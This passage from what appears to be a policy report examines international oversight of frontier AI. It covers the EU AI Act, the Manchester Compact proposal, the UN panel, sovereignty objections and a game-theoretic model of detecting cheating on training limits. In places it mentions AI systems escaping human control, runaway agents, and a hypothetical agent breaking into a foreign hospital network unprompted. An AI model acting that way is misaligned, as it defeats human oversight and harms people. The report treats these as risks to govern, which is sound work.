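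China's developers nevertheless let outsiders examine much of their work. Many publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and test a model without needing permission or a treaty. Alibaba's Qwen models alone passed three billion downloads in six months, The Next Web reports. Blablová mentions studies which found that the safeguards of some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those of comparable Western ones. But the companies choose what to publish, and outsiders see a model only after its release, when it is too late to stop its spread. Downloaded weights also reveal little about what happened during training, or about models that a company keeps for itself.

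The strongest sign of official Chinese worry was a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

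The essay is good evidence that people high in the party take the danger seriously, or at least want officials to, but weak evidence that China would accept outside checks. A party journal cannot commit the government, and a government that fears losing control of AI can respond with stricter rules at home. Chinese leaders also have reason to want information about American laboratories, because an American system that nobody could control would threaten China too. The United States would presumably ask for the same information in return, and China's answer would show how willing it is to accept checks. A Chinese proposal on who may test which models would be better evidence, as would an agreed definition of an incident for the channel with Washington.

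### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain has made a proposal that mentions checks directly. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would have four guardrails, each of which could turn out to be modest or demanding.

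| Guardrail | A modest version | A demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A statement that humans stay in control | A duty to halt any system that its operators cannot reliably shut down |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Companies publish what they choose | Governments must notify one another by a deadline |
| Independent checks | Auditors whom the developer selects | Inspectors from another country or an international body |
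| Beneficial use | A promise to share the benefits | Paid-for access for poorer countries |

The third guardrail matters most for oversight, but how much it would achieve depends on whom the checkers must be independent of. In the White House Accord, American companies have already promised audits by outsiders they choose themselves. The United States would have little reason to refuse a compact that required the same, but such a compact would add little. If the checkers also had to be independent of the host government, the compact would require more than Washington or Beijing has ever accepted on AI.

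The G20 is a sensible place to try, because all four host governments and the European Union belong to it. But it works by consensus, and its innovation ministers, including Britain's, have endorsed the Carolina Principles' opposition to new regulatory bodies.

A British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, *Business Quarter* reported in December. Until Parliament passes such a bill, Britain will be asking other governments to accept checks that its own law does not require of DeepMind.

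Britain has experience testing other countries' models. In November 2024, its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic. They had tested the model before its release. This required no treaty, but it depended on Anthropic's consent, which the company could have refused or withdrawn.

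Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 is an apparent exception. The government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint about excessive regulation. Critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, which the government denied. The official reason is less convincing because Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, when the United States also signed, although that text was hardly more precise.

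### What EU members have handed over

France is the only host government that has given a body outside its own state binding authority over its frontier developers. It did so through the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member countries. France at first wanted lighter rules. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, without penalties to begin with. The final Act went further, and all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024. The other governments could have adopted it without France, because EU countries pass such laws by qualified majority and no single government has a veto.

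The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must notify the Commission. Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
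- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand technical access, including to source code. Article 93 allows it to restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

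The EU's AI Act comes closer than any other arrangement on AI to the last row of the first section's table, a body with power to forbid a project. But the Commission can keep a model off the European market but cannot forbid a company to train it. The Act also exempts most research before a product reaches the market, and AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A French military laboratory could therefore train a very capable model without the Commission having any say.

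American companies must meet the same requirements if they sell in the EU. Such a rule, known as a market access condition, does not need the consent of the company's home government. EU officials can therefore examine a model from California even though Trump rejects "globalist" regulation. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral have signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign it but must still comply with the Act.

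The EU has loosened other parts of the law. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus deferred the duties on "high-risk" AI systems by 16 months, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). These duties cover sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The amendment left the separate duties on frontier developers in force, so the postponement does not weaken outside checks on the most capable models. It does show that governments that pool authority can also agree to delay using it.

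France has not taken the same approach in wider forums. It hosted the G7, a group of seven large democracies, at Évian in June 2026, where the leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' final texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme under which companies report on how they manage risks. France accepted the AI Act as a member of a union with a court, a common market and decades of joint lawmaking, so its consent is much weaker evidence of what it would accept from a new body that included China and the United States.

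### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is the only AI treaty that both the United States and the EU have signed. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Britain signed the convention in September 2024, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. France would be bound through the EU's membership of the convention. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

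Governments that ratify the convention are legally obliged to make sure that AI respects human rights and democratic values, which earlier texts had only recommended. Negotiators made a series of compromises to reach consensus, according to a 2026 report by ENSURED, a research project on global governance. Several are in Article 3, which applies the convention fully to public authorities but lets each government decide how to deal with the risks from private companies. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although these must still comply with international law. The article also excludes matters of national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use.

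These exceptions remove most of what would concern a host government. Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and they train each model before anyone can use it. Oversight of the remaining activities is light. Governments report to a conference of the parties on what they have done. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, cited by Computer Weekly, saw no strict criteria for enforcement. A country can also leave by notifying the Council's secretary-general.

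Governments have been slow to commit even to this convention. Fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it, according to Magliveras. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to take effect. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU join, in the document that accompanies its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The delay may have more to do with slow parliaments than with sovereignty, since the convention requires so little. Still, if governments need more than two years to ratify a treaty without inspectors, they would probably take longer to ratify one with them.

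### The UN panel, the dialogue and the votes

All four host governments take part in the UN's work on AI, which is the weakest of these arrangements. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are limited to "the non-military domain", a phrase from a late draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

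The panel has 40 experts, and no more than two may share a nationality. It must summarise existing research once a year in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. In their first report, in July 2026, the experts estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. They also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The panel cannot make companies hand over data, so its knowledge of unreleased models depends on what developers choose to reveal.

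The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN members invited. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked training and resources for poorer countries first, while most other groups put safety first. That ranking helps explain why WAICO, which offers training and technology, attracted members so quickly. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that. It cannot make binding rules, and Magliveras says there is no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

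The General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025 without a vote, so no host government had to declare itself for or against. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China and American allies in Europe voted in favour. They risked little, because the panel works from published research and has no right to enter laboratories.

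## What are the sovereignty objections, and how strong are they?

Global governance takes many forms, though officials who reject it for AI often talk as though there were only one. *Myths and Realities of Global Governance* (Hathaway, 2022) describes it as a multitude of legal arrangements, of which the UN is perhaps not even the most important. John Bolton, a critic of international organisations who later became Trump's national security adviser, also wrote in a 2016 newspaper column that international bodies take many forms and that "it serves no analytical purpose to treat them interchangeably" (quoted in *I’m a big fan of globalization*, Center for Freedom and Prosperity).

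The five most common objections are that oversight would be unconstitutional, undemocratic, dangerous to security, unequal, or too slow to be useful. Each is a serious objection to some forms of oversight but may not apply to others. The security objection comes closest to ruling out oversight altogether.

### Does the constitution allow it?

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered in 2006 that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. Over the following months she went to the friend's house at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox, door knob and car. The friend got one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law Congress had passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

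In her appeal, Bond raised the constitutional objection in its sharpest form. The US federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists, which do not include punishing ordinary local crime. But in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court had held that if a treaty is valid, so is a statute that carries it out. Bond argued that on this reading the president and the Senate could remove every limit on federal power by ratifying a treaty first.

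In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction but did not settle that argument. Six justices held that Congress had not meant the statute to reach a purely local assault, and they did not revisit *Missouri v. Holland*. The other three would have limited the treaty power itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* explains. Justice Scalia thought the power to make treaties does not include the power to implement them, so Congress must find that authority elsewhere in the Constitution. Justice Alito would have confined treaties to matters of legitimate international concern.

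Golove and Lederman (2014), in *Stepping back from the precipice in Bond*, stressed that none of the radical theories attracted more than three votes. That is only partly reassuring for treaty supporters, because Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, half of the majority, have since left the Court, and the question the majority avoided is still open.

This may not matter much for AI. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* points out that Congress can also implement treaties through its power over interstate and foreign commerce, an argument the prosecutors in Bond's case had given up. Companies sell access to frontier models across state and national borders, so Congress could almost certainly require licences, incident reports or audits without a treaty. Even on Scalia's reading, Congress could then pass a statute to carry out an AI agreement.

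Searches raise a harder problem, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable ones, protects companies as well as individuals, and cannot be overridden by a treaty. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that government safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business if the owner refuses them. But a judge can issue one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of wrongdoing by the company. Congress adopted this kind of warrant for chemical inspections. When an owner refuses entry, the government must normally get a warrant before the international inspectors go in. The chemical treaty allows such arrangements, since each party must implement it "in accordance with its constitutional processes".

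The objection is much stronger against an international body that could write new rules binding American companies directly. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol made after ratification were not law that American courts must enforce. The judges doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body in that way. This part of the objection is sound, but it mostly concerns the United States. France already applies rules made by the European Union, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute as unconstitutional.

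### Distant officials and absent voters

Bolton (2000), in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?*, states the democratic objection in its strongest form. In a democracy, people who lose a vote have to accept the result and try again at the next election. Bolton argues that international conferences give some of them a "second bite at the apple". Campaigners who are an obscure minority at home can become powerful in a treaty negotiation, then return with an international norm that their opponents never had a chance to vote on. His main example is the campaign against landmines, whose organisers took part in the talks almost as equals of governments.

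Bolton's best example is the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the US Senate rejected in October 1999. The Clinton administration then announced that the United States would keep refraining from tests, citing the duty of signatories under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, another treaty the United States had never ratified. Bolton accepts that the president could have continued the freeze on his own constitutional authority. He objects that officials relied on one unratified treaty to justify complying with another that elected senators had just voted down.

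Jeremy Rabkin, an American legal scholar, sets out the theory behind these objections in *Law Without Nations?*, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed in *The Need for Nations* for The New Republic. Rabkin argues that a state can impose a law on citizens who dislike it because they accept a common authority whose officials answer to them. Nations have no such authority, so he thinks international law should consist of agreements that governments enforce by retaliation, so that if one side stops complying, the others stop too. He would rather leave the most divisive questions without any law than put them under officials whom nobody can vote out.

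Nagel asks why a treaty could not delegate authority. European Union members have done this while keeping control of enforcement and the right to leave. But he concedes most of Rabkin's case. The EU depends on shared interests and values that do not exist worldwide, and trade is the only field where common interest has reliably outweighed conflict globally. People will accept an institution's authority only once it has used that authority well, and it cannot do so until they accept it. Nagel thinks that trusting an institution before it has proved itself may be too much to ask in matters of war and peace. Frontier AI is hard to classify as a matter of either trade or war, because companies sell it like any other product and armies also want it.

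Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that critics who make this objection compare international bodies with an idealised version of democracy at home. Real legislatures often serve small, organised groups at the expense of everyone else, which is why democracies give some decisions to courts and central banks. International rules can also limit these groups' influence. Before 1934, members of the US Congress traded votes for tariffs that helped particular industries, and consumers, who each lost a little, did not organise against them. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of that year let the president cut American tariffs in return for cuts abroad. This gave exporters a reason to lobby for open trade, and the protected industries no longer dominated tariff policy.

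Interests in AI are divided in a similar way. A handful of rich companies would bear the cost of safety rules, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a disaster, including people who never think about AI. Politicians who hesitate to burden American companies alone might be more willing if Chinese companies faced the same burden. An international rule could then help voters get protection that domestic lobbying had blocked.

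Critics replied that better policies and stronger rights are not the same as democratic procedure. Keohane and colleagues answered, in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, that popular participation differs from representation, and that limiting participation can improve representation. In their original article, which is more cautious, they accept that an expert body which repeatedly overrode an informed and fairly represented public would be undemocratic, however wise its decisions. They also criticise the UN Security Council's terrorism sanctions, under which governments froze the assets of about 450 people and organisations in Europe without the safeguards normally given to an accused person.

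They expect international bodies to be good for democracy mainly when well-functioning democracies predominate among the members, a condition that fits AI badly. An agreement without China would leave out the second most important host government. An agreement with China as an equal partner might still be worth having, but its supporters could not easily defend it as an improvement to American democracy. Organised interests are also active at international level. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the UN's new AI for Good Global Commission includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society or universities. This does little damage because the commission has no regulatory power, but a body with such power would attract the same companies, and they would have more at stake.

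There remains the question of what would give such a body any right to make rules. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, reject three common answers:

- **The consent of states.** Many governments abuse their own citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on.
- **The consent of democracies.** This is better, but officials in a distant bureaucracy still make many decisions that no voter ever considered, and some of these affect people in other countries.
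- **Global democracy.** No worldwide public exists that could run one.

Their own standard requires less than perfect justice. An institution must not persist in serious injustices such as violations of basic human rights, must do better than the feasible alternatives, and must broadly keep to its stated goals and procedures. It must also expose itself to informed outside criticism and be able to revise its aims. They treat the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies as normally necessary, and suggest that members might have to reaffirm the founding treaty periodically.

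An AI inspectorate could meet this standard if it published its methods and if its mandate lapsed unless members renewed it. The renewal requirement would also answer part of Bolton's complaint, because a later Congress could refuse to renew. But China and the United States could then rely on each other's promises only until the next renewal. The democratic objection is still strong against a body that could forbid an AI project outright, but it is weak against inspectors who report what they find and leave the decision to elected governments.

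### Secrets and the lead

Trump has already made the main security objection, that a country that is ahead does not open its work to the country behind. The objection is stronger for AI than for most industries. A trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it has nearly the whole product. A training method may be an idea that an inspector can remember and take away. If the gap between the leading countries is only about seven months, as Epoch AI's average suggests, one good idea could close a noticeable part of it.

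American senators raised a milder version of this worry about chemical plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two main concerns throughout the debate on the Chemical Weapons Convention were protecting American businesses from intrusive inspection and doubt that the treaty would disarm anyone. The first attempt at ratification, with seven conditions and eleven declarations attached, never reached a vote of the full Senate. The second succeeded in 1997 with pages of conditions, and senators demanded further protection for industry before passing the law that put the inspections into effect. So the security objection delayed and changed the inspections but did not prevent them.

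That precedent is encouraging but limited. A stolen frontier model could help a rival's armed forces, which is a more serious risk than the money a stolen chemical process could cost a company. The United States would refuse to take that risk, and so would other governments.

Checks differ greatly in what they expose. A report that a model has escaped its operators' control need not reveal how the company trained it. A count of the chips in a data centre reveals its computing capacity but no training methods. Engineers have also proposed ways to prove particular facts about a training run while keeping the rest secret. A government's wish to protect model weights is therefore a reason to refuse only the most intrusive of these checks.

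People who raise this objection usually add that the United States would obey an agreement while China cheated. They may well be right, since American companies face an independent press, courts and employees who can speak out. But inspectors need more access to catch cheating, and more access makes espionage easier. A government that complains about both is asking for thorough inspections of other countries and shallow inspections of its own, which no rival would agree to.

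Exempting military work, as the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act both do, makes it much easier for governments to consent, but it leaves out the projects that a rival government fears most. Exemptions therefore don't solve the problem either, and the security objection remains stronger than the others. The leading country has good reason to refuse close inspection until its fear of what rivals might build, or lose control of, outweighs its fear of what they might learn from inspecting it.

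### Rules that freeze the ranking

India refused to sign the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which put the five states that had already tested weapons in one class and everyone else in another. Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in a 1998 essay. The complaint was about military power as well as prestige, because the states that wrote the rules kept the weapons that the rules denied to others.

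Several governments now fear the same will happen with AI. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping has spoken of preventing "new historical injustices". At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, how developing countries could have real power over AI's rules and not just "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker writes.

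If a treaty required a licence for every training run above some size, the companies that had already trained such models would keep them, while a newcomer in Brazil or India would need permission from a body that the leaders had designed. Belfield's proposal to withhold chips from countries without certified regulation would have a similar effect. Poor countries might sign anyway, but Buchanan and Keohane doubt that such signatures show free consent, because staying out of an important institution would often do a weak state too much harm. China can also argue that such rules favour the United States, because a freeze at today's capabilities would keep China in second place.

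The best answer to the objection that international rules rank states is that states are also ranked without them. Weak states form the majority in most international bodies, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that powerful states threaten them less inside such bodies than outside them. When the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, customers abroad had no rule to cite and nobody to appeal to. According to Zweifel-Keegan, American technology executives feared the episode would hurt their sales abroad.

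The United States and China both offer other countries technology instead of a vote. According to a White House summary of his speeches in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios warned that developing countries were falling behind and urged them to adopt AI in health care, education and farming. China offers models that anyone can download. Zweifel-Keegan doubts that this brings much independence, since countries that build on Chinese models also adopt their design and hardware requirements.

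The equality objection would be decisive against a treaty that let the countries now leading in AI keep what it forbade to others, and many governments would be right to refuse it. The objection is much weaker against a rule that applied the same thresholds everywhere, because the first companies to cross them would be American and Chinese. Countries without frontier developers object to rules that the leading countries write for everyone else, but they have little reason to oppose inspections in California or Hangzhou.

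### Too slow for the technology

Even UN officials argue that international bodies cannot keep up. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said in Geneva that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, said AI's infrastructure was moving "at the pace of capital rather than the pace of institutions". Stokel-Walker quotes both.

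The chemical treaty shows how slow a successful agreement can be. The United States signed it in January 1993, ratified it in 1997 and passed the law to carry it out in 1998. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling at the rate the UN's scientific panel estimates, it would double about seven to twelve times in four years, so a limit written into a treaty at signature could be irrelevant by the time the treaty took effect.

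Technical standards offer one way round this. Bilel Jamoussi, who helps run the ITU's standards work, calls them the most practical entry point for cooperation. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what its backers describe as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. The backers are now turning it into a testing system. Companies follow such standards without a treaty because, according to the head of another standards organisation, they bring credibility and market access.

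But whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as safe. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the ITU's testing project. An American official would probably raise the security objection to this, or complain that the United States had lost influence over the rules. Standards avoid the delays of treaty-making, but governments still have to decide whose standards to trust.

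Another remedy is to put a general duty in the treaty and let experts revise the details. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten existing controls on chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. For AI, experts who don't answer to voters would decide on thresholds and tests, and the faster they could act, the stronger the democratic and constitutional objections would be. A government cannot reasonably object both that an international body is too slow and that it has too much power to act on its own.

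National governments are slow too. Congress and the British Parliament have yet to pass a general law on frontier AI. A slow international body may still be useful where national regulators cannot reach, such as inside a foreign data centre. The competence objection is convincing against a UN body that tried to write detailed engineering rules, but weak against a duty to report serious accidents, because that duty would barely change as models improved.

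### What other states can claim

All five objections start from the sovereignty of the country that hosts the developers, but the countries that would suffer from an accident are sovereign too. The classic ruling on what such countries can demand came from a dispute about a metal smelter in Trail, British Columbia.

A private company owned the smelter, whose sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged land in Washington State. In 1935 the United States and Canada signed a convention, which *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* reproduces along with the key part of the award. Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments left the rest to a tribunal with one member from each country and a neutral chairman. In 1938 the tribunal awarded another $78,000 for the years up to 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN-run database of environmental law.

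The final award, in 1941, set out the general rule that a state may not use its land, or let anyone else use it, in a way that sends harmful fumes into another country, when the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, although the government neither owned nor ran it. The tribunal had studied the smelter's monthly sulphur figures, and its technical consultants had supervised a two-and-a-half-year trial period, before it set rules for how the smelter had to operate. Canada had, in effect, accepted international oversight of a private company, and nobody now regards it as less sovereign as a result.

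No international tribunal had ever decided a case about air pollution, so the members reasoned by analogy from disputes between American states and one between Swiss cantons over a shooting range that endangered the neighbours. The Swiss court had required improvements to the range but refused to demand that all danger be removed. It also held that a canton need not take more precautions near its border than in its interior. An American government could use the same reasoning today to argue that it owes foreigners no more protection from an AI model than it gives Americans.

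The rule spread slowly beyond smelters. The Stockholm Declaration of 1972 made states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of others. Even so, a moot court memorandum from the International Law Students Association advised that counsel would be "hard pressed" to show a generally accepted norm against cross-border pollution. The International Court of Justice has since recognised the duty as part of international law. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, it treated prevention as a matter of due diligence, meaning that a state must take reasonable care but does not guarantee that no harm will occur.

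How far this applies to AI developers depends on the kind of harm. The closest parallel would be an AI agent in a Californian data centre that broke into a foreign hospital's network without being told to and caused deaths. The activity would be on American territory, the harm would be serious, and private ownership would be no defence. The US government would have to show that it had taken reasonable care, which is harder with a voluntary testing scheme than with binding rules.

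A claim would be much weaker if criminals abroad used an American model to rob a bank, because the criminals would have chosen the target and the bank's government would have to prove how much the model had contributed. The United States lost its later claims in the Trail case on a similar question of proof. It alleged acute damage over about 6,000 acres after 1937, but the tribunal found that it had not proved any, according to the fuller text in *Trail Smelter Arbitration*. If the criminals had downloaded the model and run it on their own machines, there might be no records. Job losses from foreign AI would almost certainly fall outside the rule.

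The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to write down the duty of prevention in a set of articles in 2001. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so they fit the worst fears about AI. They also call on governments to require prior authorisation for risky activities and to notify countries that might be affected. But they apply only to harm through "physical consequences", which might include a power cut though probably not stolen data. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty.

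Enforcement is the larger gap. The Trail tribunal could decide the case only because Canada had agreed to it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a country harmed by their companies' models would usually have no court to go to. The Trail principle still defeats the common argument that what a private company does at home is no business of other countries. It gives those countries a claim to due care and compensation, but no right to inspect a laboratory before harm occurs.

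### Objections that a better design could answer

| Objection | The design it hits hardest | A design that mostly avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | A body whose new rules bind companies directly | A treaty that each country carries out through its own laws and warrants |
| Democratic | A body that can forbid a project | Inspectors who report, while elected governments decide |
| Security | Access to model weights and training methods | Incident reports, and checks that reveal only what the agreement limits |
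| Equality | Privileges that only today's leaders keep | The same thresholds for every country |
| Competence | Technical limits fixed in the treaty's text | A lasting general duty, with details that experts can revise |

No single design could fully satisfy all five objections, since letting experts revise the rules makes updates faster but reduces democratic control to some extent. Still, a treaty that required incident reports and national audits, with the same thresholds for everyone, would avoid the worst of each problem. A government that objected only to particular designs ought to be willing to discuss such a treaty.

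The American vote against the UN's scientific panel suggests that some objections go further, to the UN having any role at all. The panel only summarises research, which threatens neither the Fourth Amendment nor the American lead in AI. No change of design would answer such an objection. Yet the same administration later agreed to an incident channel with China, its main rival, that would involve no third party.

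## Why do states ever agree to limit themselves?

The United States gives up little by setting up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, because neither government gains if a warning about a runaway AI agent fails to reach the right officials. A promise to hold back a training run is harder to keep, because whichever side secretly broke it would get ahead. Much of the research on international cooperation starts from this difference in what a government could gain by cheating.

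### Rules that need policing and rules that do not

Two ships meeting in a narrow channel need a rule about which side to pass on. Either side will do, and once captains have settled on one, a captain who deviates gains nothing and risks a collision. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Governments may argue over which rule to adopt, because one may suit some of them better, but the rule needs little policing afterwards. An agreed format for AI incident reports would be a rule of this kind.

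Arms races are often prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by breaking a rule whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. A country that builds missiles gains an advantage if its rival holds back, and avoids being exposed if its rival builds too. Both therefore build, and end up poorer and no safer.

A government that expects to deal with the same rival for years may give up a quick gain to keep the rival's cooperation later. Game theorists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s, according to Dai, a scholar of how treaties are monitored. In that research, an institution's main job is to find out who is cheating. Detecting cheating would not help with a government that prefers racing to any available deal, which game theorists call deadlock.

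### How quickly must a rival discover cheating?

Suppose two governments promise to hold back their largest training runs. In each period, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each government and mutual racing is worth 1. A government that trains in secret while its rival holds back gets 5. The rival discovers the cheating after k periods, and both race from then on. Each government values the next period at a fraction d of the current one.

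A government that keeps the deal gets 3 in every period, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A cheat gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which adds up to (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the deal is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or:

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in each period before discovery, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls afterwards. With d = 0.9, a six-period delay before discovery is short enough (0.9^6 is about 0.53), but seven periods is too long (0.9^7 is about 0.48).

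Suppose both governments believe the winner of the race takes nearly everything, so successful cheating is worth 9. The threshold rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, and with d = 0.9, restraint holds only if the rival discovers the cheating within two periods. The table gives the longest detection delay at which restraint still holds.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Cheating pays 5 | Cheating pays 9 |
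|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68 periods | 28 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods | 2 periods |
| 0.8 | 3 periods | 1 period |
| 0.7 | 1 period | Restraint fails |

Fear of the race has the opposite effect. If both governments thought racing would probably end in disaster, and valued it at −3 instead of 1, the threshold with a cheating payoff of 9 would fall back to 6/12, or 0.5, and the rival would again have six periods.

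Even when the arithmetic allows restraint to last, governments may still race, because racing is also stable if each expects the other to do it. The example also assumes that cheating is discovered before the cheat has won for good. If the cheat had already won and kept its 9 in every later period, no value of d would be high enough to deter it. Real monitors make mistakes, and a false alarm could end a deal that both sides were keeping. A company might also break the rules without its government's knowledge.

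Another assumption is that the injured side always responds. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Quick detection would do much less to deter a rival that expected this.

### Haggling over the terms

In the example, the two governments have only one possible deal. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that real governments must first choose among many possible deals, which they rank differently. He therefore rejects sorting issues into either coordination problems or prisoner's dilemmas. Nearly every agreement involves both, because governments bargain over the terms and then have to enforce them.

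His model joins the two stages. The enforcement stage is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a delay before detection, and it produces the same condition as the example above, in continuous time. The bargaining stage is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred version of the deal while both go without its benefits. Governments that care a lot about the future can enforce more agreements, but they also have more to gain from better terms, so they hold out longer.

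In one of Fearon's numerical examples, going without a deal hurts both sides, and each discounts the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest case, they have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. By his formula, a discount rate of 2 percent would lengthen the average wait to five years. This result depends on the model allowing only two versions of the deal. When negotiators can offer any compromise in between, as they usually can, bargaining theory has no clear result about delay.

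Secrecy makes bargaining harder. In a study of the causes of war, Fearon (1995) argued that two states can fail to reach a bargain that would suit both because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. A government is in that position if only it knows how good its unreleased models are.

Fearon's cases come mostly from trade and the Cold War. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to make a deal expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fear of cheating was not the main obstacle in either round.

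In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Fearon reads this as a plan to hold out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded from the same period that most American officials preferred the arms race to any treaty they could get, a situation known as deadlock. Dulles's memo supports Fearon, but it is one document, and Fearon calls his evidence preliminary. Drezner (2000) found the opposite pattern in economic sanctions that several countries impose together, which failed because governments and companies stopped complying rather than because of bargaining problems.

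Fearon also points out that historians who study only serious negotiations will underestimate the danger of cheating. Governments that think a deal would be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, so they may talk for show or sign something vague. Serious negotiations happen mostly where enforcement already looks possible.

### Does good compliance show that treaties work?

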